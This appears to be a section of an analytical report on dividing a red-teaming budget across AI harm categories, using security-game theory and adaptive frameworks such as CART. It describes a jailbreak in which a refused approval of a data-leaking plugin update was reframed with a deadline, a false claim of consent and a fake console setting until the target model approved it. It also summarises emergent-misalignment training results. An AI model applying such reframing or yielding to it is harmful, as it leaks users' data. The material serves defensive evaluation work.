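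In the second case, the developer can try every plan within each group. If 40 categories form eight groups of five, the developer checks 8 × 32 = 256 combinations instead of about a trillion. The method runs in polynomial time as long as the size of the largest group grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of categories.

In the third case, harms overlap but never amplify each other. Finding the best plan is then a submodular minimisation problem, which known algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Harms that amplify each other worry red teams most, and they don't have this structure.

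Wang and colleagues obtain both easy cases by replacing the fixed budget with a penalty for each covered category. For separate groups, keeping the fixed budget adds little work, because the developer can find the best plan in each group for every number of covered categories, then use dynamic programming to divide the budget among the groups. The penalty matters more for overlapping harms, because a strict limit on the number of categories can make submodular minimisation hard.

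When interactions are numerous but mostly weak, the developer can ignore the small ones. Wang and colleagues set every combination weight below some threshold to zero, which often breaks the list into separate groups. If the adversary exploits at most k categories, the error in the value is at most 2^(k+1) times the threshold. With k = 2 and a threshold of 0.05, the error is at most 0.4. In most of the networks they tested, including an Italian communication network with 39 nodes, accepting a 10% error made the groups small enough to solve quickly.

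### The nearest additive game

Another approach is to keep the fast additive algorithms and choose better harm weights. Clanin and Bhattacharya define the nearest additive game as the one whose weights minimize the sum of squared errors in predicted harm, as in ordinary regression, over every set the adversary could exploit. They prove that exactly one list of weights achieves this minimum.

In the three-category game, the adversary can exploit any one category, with harms of 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, or any pair, with harms of 10 for A–B and 7 for each of the others. The best-fitting regression weights for these six harms are 4.2 for A, 4.2 for B and 3.2 for C. The regression spreads the extra harm of the pair A–B over A and B, and lowers C's weight slightly to compensate.

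| Method | Coverage of A, B, C | Loss it predicts | Actual loss if adversary exploits A and B | Actual loss if adversary exploits C and one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 0.273, 0.273, 0.455 | 4.36 | 6.18 | 4.36 |
| Nearest additive game | 0.396, 0.396, 0.208 | 5.07 | 4.45 | 4.98 |
| Exact solution | 0.368, 0.368, 0.263 | 4.84 | 4.84 | 4.84 |

The nearest additive game loses 4.98 in the worst case, only 3% more than the exact solution.

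The formula for the weights printed in the paper contains a sign error. The correct version uses γᵢ, the total harm of all the sets that include category i, and Γ, the sum of these totals. If a is the number of sets that include a given category, b the number that include a given pair, and m the number of categories, then

weight of i = [γᵢ − bΓ/(a + (m − 1)b)] / (a − b).

Here a is 3, b is 1, the totals are 20, 20 and 18, and Γ is 58. A's weight is therefore (20 − 11.6)/2 = 4.2.

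Clanin and Bhattacharya tested the idea on a standard model of a power grid with 14 junctions, in which the attacker and the defender each choose two lines. They defined an attack's harm as the disturbance it causes across the grid.

| Method | Value of the game | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 15.123 | |
| Nearest additive game | 17.815 | 17.8% |
| Adding the harms of single lines | 20.614 | 36.3% |

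The nearest game halves the error, but these figures measure only how well each method predicts the loss, not how much the defender would lose by using the approximate mix in the real game. In the three-category example, simple addition underestimates the optimal loss by only 10%, but using its mix leads to a loss 28% above the optimum. Clanin and Bhattacharya leave open which kinds of game make the approximate mix safe to use.

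The regression is a particular concern for long lists because it gives every set equal importance, while the adversary looks for the worst one. Suppose the list has 40 categories and only A and B interact, with the same extra harm of 4. The regression then fits 820 sets and raises the weight of A from 3 to only 3.1. A developer who knows of one dangerous pair would do better to keep it as a virtual target.

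### Are AI failure categories independent?

The evidence suggests that failure categories often aren't independent. A single universal jailbreak can cause failures in several categories at once. Saban's groupings of failed tasks, described in the previous section, also include tasks from different benchmark subjects. Gray Swan's results for three models released in November 2026 fit the same pattern, since the models rank in the same order for chemical misuse, biological misuse and cheating. However, three models are a small sample, and two of them come from the same company.

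When categories share a weakness, an hour spent searching for universal jailbreaks may reduce several residual harms at once, as a suite that covers many categories does. But shared weaknesses also make extreme losses more likely. Under the 100-hour plan from the section on testing hours, A, B and C all stay open in 14% of cases if the categories are independent, and in up to 38% if one weakness lies behind all three. In those cases, an adversary who exploits all three causes the full loss of 23. The average additive loss from such an adversary is the same whether or not the categories are independent.

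Training can also link categories. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. This shows that a narrow change to a model can affect its behaviour far outside the category the change concerns. Because the experiment trained the model to behave badly, it doesn't show how far the effects of an ordinary safety fix spread.

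If fixing one category affects another by a known amount, the effect is easy to include in the calculation. Suppose that in the five-category game, fixing A makes B more vulnerable, so that each unit of coverage in A cancels 0.1 units in B. The problem is still a linear program, and the best mix becomes 0.747 for A, 0.759 for B and 0.494 for C. The loss rises from 2.35 to 2.53. If fixing A helped B by the same amount, the loss would fall to 2.17. To find out which case applies, the developer has to retest B after fixing A, which uses part of the same budget.

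## How adaptive red-teaming systems spend a budget

A minimax plan fixes each category's share of the budget before testing starts, using estimated harm weights. Automated red-teaming systems usually choose each test based on the results of earlier ones instead, and spend more of the budget where they have already found failures.

### Thompson sampling with two categories

A common rule for choosing the next test is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. For each category, the system counts the tests so far, n, and the failures among them, f. These counts define a beta distribution, Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is. The distribution has mean (f + 1)/(n + 2) and narrows as tests accumulate.

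Suppose a system has found 3 failures in 10 tests of category X, and none in 2 tests of category Y. The next round goes like this:

1. The counts give Beta(4, 8) for X, with a mean of 0.33, and Beta(1, 3) for Y, with a mean of 0.25.
2. The system draws one random failure rate from each distribution, say 0.29 for X and 0.41 for Y.
3. It tests Y, which has the higher draw.
4. If the test finds a failure, Y's distribution becomes Beta(2, 3), with a mean of 0.40. If it doesn't, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 4), with a mean of 0.20.

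The table shows how Y's results change its chance of getting the next test, while X stays at 3 failures in 10.

| Failures found in Y | Estimated failure rate | Chance that the next test goes to Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 0 of 3 | 0.20 | 24% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.40 | 59% |
| 0 of 10 | 0.08 | 4.5% |

If every failure rate was equally plausible before testing, this chance is the probability that Y fails more often than X, given the results so far. A category with few tests therefore still has a fair chance of being tested again, while one with many tests and no failures is rarely tested again.

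### How CART chooses its tests

CART, the Microsoft Research framework from September 2026, uses this rule. One model, the Challenger, writes a test. The model under test, the Target, responds, and a third, the Judge, decides whether the response is a failure. The 12 default risk categories range from prompt injection to refusing harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues ran CART for 1,000 rounds on each of two collections of test cases and for 3,200 rounds on a third. Each round is one test. CART first tests every category once, and it reserves every fourth round for a test adapted from an existing case. In each remaining round, it enters "weakness pursuit" with probability 0.55. It then picks a category by Thompson sampling and a random attack strategy, excluding those meant for broad coverage. Otherwise, it also samples a category but can use any eligible strategy. The 0.55 probability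 therefore seems to affect the choice of strategy more than the choice of category. On this schedule, weakness pursuit takes up about 400 of 1,000 rounds.

The Thompson draw uses only the Judge's pass or fail verdict. The Judge also rates each failure's severity, how widespread the damage would be, how reproducible the failure is, and its own confidence. CART combines these ratings into a risk score out of 5, with severity contributing 35%. The score sets the failure's priority for review and helps the Challenger write later tests.

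### Results against fixed prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared CART with fixed replay, which sends stored prompts to the Target unchanged. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For every model with a baseline, CART had a higher failure rate and average risk score. The gap was widest for agents with tools, where fixed replay found almost no failures.

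In one pair of tests, the Target first had to decide whether to automatically approve a plugin update that would send users' full prompts to a remote server, and its answer was no. The Challenger then rewrote the prompt to set the decision in a law firm's software console, added a deadline and a claim that the lawyers had agreed, and required the answer to be a single row of data. The Target approved the update this time, even though it recorded that the update had a truncated signature and would leak documents. This failure scored 4.4 out of 5.

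In the experiment with the most detailed figures, Kimi K2.6 was the Target, and each of the seven models took a turn as Challenger and as Judge. Fixed replay found failures in 0% to 5.5% of tests, depending on the Judge. The 49 adaptive runs found them in 8.1% to 77% of tests. The choice of Challenger explained 73.9% of the variation between these runs, and the choice of Judge only 5.6%. GPT-5.5 was the best Challenger, averaging 57.8%, while no other model averaged more than 26%.

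The experiments don't show how much of this gain came from Thompson sampling. CART both chose the categories and had the Challenger write new prompts, and the new prompts alone might explain most of the difference. To find out, one could give the same Challenger an equal number of tests in every category. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each component.

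CART didn't always find more risk than fixed replay. In tests of whether Kimi follows instructions correctly, the average risk score was 0.52 under fixed replay and 0.17 under CART. This comparison is only rough because the two sets of tests differed.

### Where the tests went

On 76 cases drawn mostly from catalogues of AI threats, CART ran most of its tests in two categories, uncertainty calibration (whether a model admits what it doesn't know) and cascading hallucination (whether it builds on an earlier falsehood). A third category, model-identity exposure (revealing or inventing facts about the model's origins), had the highest failure rate but got fewer tests. Thompson sampling alone would eventually favour that category, so other parts of the system, such as the rounds reserved for existing cases, probably affected the split too.

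On 760 prompts from three standard benchmarks, the categories with high failure rates included model-identity exposure, excessive refusal and hallucination. Jailbreak susceptibility had one of the lowest failure rates. On 3,254 agent cases, malicious tool registration, in which an agent accepts a rogue tool, received the most tests and accounted for the most failures.

Two runs show how unevenly tests can be split across categories. In a run of 282 tests in which Kimi played all three roles, hallucination got 75 tests and cascading hallucination 38, together 40% of the total, while malicious tool registration got only four. In a 99-round run on another model, the first pass over the 12 categories found no failures. The first failure came in round 13, in cascading hallucination, and 58 of the 87 tests after the first pass went to the two weakest categories. The other ten categories got about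 four tests each in total. Four tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 53%, by the method in the section on estimating failure rates.

### Discovered failures are not failure rates in use

Zhang and colleagues repeatedly warn that their results describe what the search found and do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment. CART is designed to concentrate on weak spots, so the failure rate it finds depends on where it searched.

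For example, suppose a model fails 2% of tests in one category and 40% in another. If a search puts 8 of its 100 tests in the first category and 92 in the second, the measured failure rate will be about 37%. An even split would give 21% for the same model. If only 1% of real use falls in the second category, users of that model will see failures 2.4% of the time.

Running more tests can stabilize a failure rate without removing its dependence on the models that run the search. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the average failure rate over the seven Judges moved by only 0.1 percentage points between 225 and 285 tests, but the individual rates settled between 27.7%, with Claude as Judge, and 77.0%, with Gemini.

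### Finding failures and limiting the worst loss

Now suppose the category that fails 2% of the time is severe, with a harm weight of 10, and the one that fails 40% of the time is mild, with a harm weight of 1. The adversary keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, even when each attempt has only a 2% chance.

To compare the two objectives, assume that each category contains one exploitable failure, each test finds it with the stated probability, and engineers wait until all 100 tests are over to fix what the testers found. By a rough calculation, Thompson sampling would give the severe category about eight of the 100 tests.

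| Plan | Tests of severe category | Tests of mild category | Failed tests expected | Largest residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8 | 92 | 37 | 8.51 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 21 | 3.64 |
| Minimax | 100 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |

The minimax plan produces the fewest failed tests and leaves the smallest worst-case loss. It ignores the mild category because an adversary can do only 1 unit of harm there, and 100 tests are not quite enough to reduce the possible harm in the severe category to that level. Under Thompson sampling, most of the 37 failed tests are repeats of a single mild failure. Judging the red team by its number of failed tests would favor the worst of these plans.

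If the adversary had only one attempt, the mild category would matter more, because its expected harm would be 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the severe category. The two objectives conflict here because an adversary can keep trying.

### Bringing the two closer together

Weighting findings by severity isn't enough in this example. A test of the severe category finds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 units of harm on average, and a test of the mild one finds 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so a system that knew both rates would still always test the mild category. A system that was still learning the rates would spend many early tests on the severe category, because it takes a long run of tests with few failures to show that the failure rate is below 4%, the point at which both categories would yield equal harm per test. It would shift back to the mild category as the evidence accumulated.

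CART's own risk score would help even less because it compresses large differences in harm. A trivial failure that is certain and fully reproducible scores 2.6, while the worst possible failure scores 5, less than twice as much.

Updating after fixes has a much larger effect. Suppose engineers fix each failure as soon as testers find it, and the system takes into account that the failure is probably gone. After six tests of the mild category, there is a 95% chance that the testers have found its failure, so the next test there is less likely to find anything than a test of the severe category. The table shows where 100 tests go if the system knows both failure rates and always picks the test with the highest expected return.

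| What the system counts | Tests of severe category | Tests of mild category | Largest residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, without updating | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Failures weighted by severity, without updating | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Failures, updating after fixes | 90 | 10 | 1.62 |
| Failures weighted by severity, updating after fixes | 94 | 6 | 1.50 |

With both changes, the result is close to the minimax loss of 1.33. The system's rule still differs from minimax because it now minimises average harm, like the developer in the earlier comparison who knows how often each attack will come. The improvement also depends on each category having a single failure. If the mild category has hundreds of variants and each fix removes only one, the system will keep finding them and spending its budget on that category.

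Old results can also mislead a search. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) finds that past success rates help to decide which attacks to try first, but become less reliable once defences change. CART's category counts are totals over a whole run, during which the Target doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues suggest using CART's findings to retrain the model, then testing it again with new adaptive runs and cases kept out of the training.

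Setting a minimum number of tests per category is the simplest safeguard, but the minimum must be large enough to find rare failures. CART's minimum is one test, which has a 2% chance of finding the failure in the severe category. A minimum of 35 tests would cut that category's residual harm from 10 to 4.93. With 12 categories, this would take 420 tests out of a 1,000-round run. Zhang and colleagues warn that a long list of categories can spread a fixed budget too thinly for reliable estimates.

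*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines two of these changes. Its search maximises the total vulnerability score of the prompts it finds, weighting each of six categories by importance. The search must also reach a minimum level of coverage, defined as the share of categories in which at least one prompt has exposed a failure. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the method found 47 vulnerabilities, 21 of them highly severe, with at least one in every category. Human experts using the same number of queries found 12 vulnerabilities.

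These systems count a category as covered once the search finds one failure in it, even if nobody has fixed that failure, so their coverage differs from coverage in the security game. A category with only rare failures could use up many tests without ever being covered, so a minimum number of tests per category would be easier to guarantee. Because the objective adds up scores over all prompts, many mild findings can still outweigh a severe one.

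### Does adaptive search avoid the need for harm estimates?

Adaptive search lets the developer start without a list of harm weights. The system learns failure rates as it searches, and the Judge rates severity only after a failure is found.

A rule that counts failures implicitly estimates that they are all equally harmful, which is often wrong. Rating severity afterwards doesn't fully correct this, because only failures the search has found can be rated. In CART's profile of a model's weaknesses, a category with no failures found scores zero whether it is harmless or just hard to test, so biological misuse could look the same as a category where nothing can go wrong.

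Adaptive search can help with only one part of a harm weight, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and not with severity. It is more natural to set each category's budget using severity estimates and a minimax calculation, and to use adaptive search to choose the prompts within each category. Nothing in CART's results conflicts with this.

### Learning from repeated attacks

Researchers have also studied learning in repeated security games, where the defender chooses a mix, attackers respond, and the defender adjusts the mix before the next round. The defender learns from real attacks, whereas CART learns from its own tests.

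The usual measure of success is regret, which *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) defines as the defender's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. *Meta-Learning in Games* (2022) notes that the defender's payoff depends on how attackers respond to the defender's strategy. A fair comparison therefore has to include the attacks that the same attackers would have made against the fixed strategy.

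In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes to change arbitrarily from round to round. They prove that the defender can keep expected regret over T rounds from growing faster than the square root of T, even if the defender sees only the combined result of each round and can't tell who attacked. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

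Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes four times as many rounds. Ignoring constant factors, total regret after 10,000 rounds is 100 at this rate, compared with 464 under an earlier guarantee that grew as T^(2/3).

In a zero-sum game, a regret guarantee also limits the loss itself. The minimax mix is one of the fixed mixes in the comparison, and it loses at most v per round whatever the attackers do. The best fixed mix loses no more than that, so the learner's average loss is at most v plus its average regret. If attackers are predictable, the best fixed mix may lose much less than v, which lowers the limit on the learner's loss.

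The guarantee can stay weak for many rounds. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a method with an average regret of at most 2√(k/T), where k is the number of attacker types, T is the number of rounds, and losses lie between 0 and 1. With five types, this bound takes 2,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. Losses in the original five-category example go up to 10, so the same bound there is 1 unit of harm. The guaranteed average loss after 2,000 rounds is therefore 3.35, compared with 2.35 for a developer who used the minimax mix from the first round. Computation can also be an obstacle, because the general version of the learning problem is NP-hard.

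These methods also need harm estimates. Chen and colleagues assume that the defender and the attackers know each other's payoffs. *Meta-Learning in Games* points out that low regret is impossible without some prior knowledge of the attackers, so it assumes that each one belongs to a known list of types. The defender learns which types appear and how often, but must already know what each type wants and how much harm it can do.

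An average over thousands of rounds is a reasonable target for fraud or spam, where the developer can absorb early losses and learn from them, but a poor one for a category where one successful attack could be catastrophic. The repeated game would be a better model of testing after release if the developer kept reassigning reviewers during deployment, as Kim and colleagues propose, because the developer would then choose a new mix in every round.

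### What developers publish about their effort

An outsider would need to know how much testing each category received to compare a real developer's budget with any of these rules. The main published figures are totals, with no split by category. OpenAI reports 700,000 GPU hours of automated jailbreak search for GPT-5.6. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, SC Media reports from the model's system card that a public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only for specific tasks, and no universal ones.

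Reports give results by category more often than they give effort by category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model refused known jailbreaks for biological, violent and cybersecurity requests, but the accompanying text doesn't give the number of hours or tests spent on each area. In another evaluation, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model succeeds only if it withstands every attack in a budget of n attempts. This measure represents the patient adversary of a security game better than an average over attempts would.

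Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company kept a wider safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity. Its safeguards therefore block dangerous requests and also some harmless ones from ordinary users. A developer can use a wider margin like this to reduce the harm from an undertested category without finding more failures.

Even a large total of testing hours is little guide to the worst category's coverage without knowing how the hours were split. Suppose a developer spends 1,000 hours on 12 categories, testing finds failures at the rate of 0.02 used in the section on testing hours, and fixes are perfect. An even split gives every category 83 hours and a coverage of 0.81. If 900 of those hours go to one category, the other 11 get about nine hours each, for a coverage of only 0.17.
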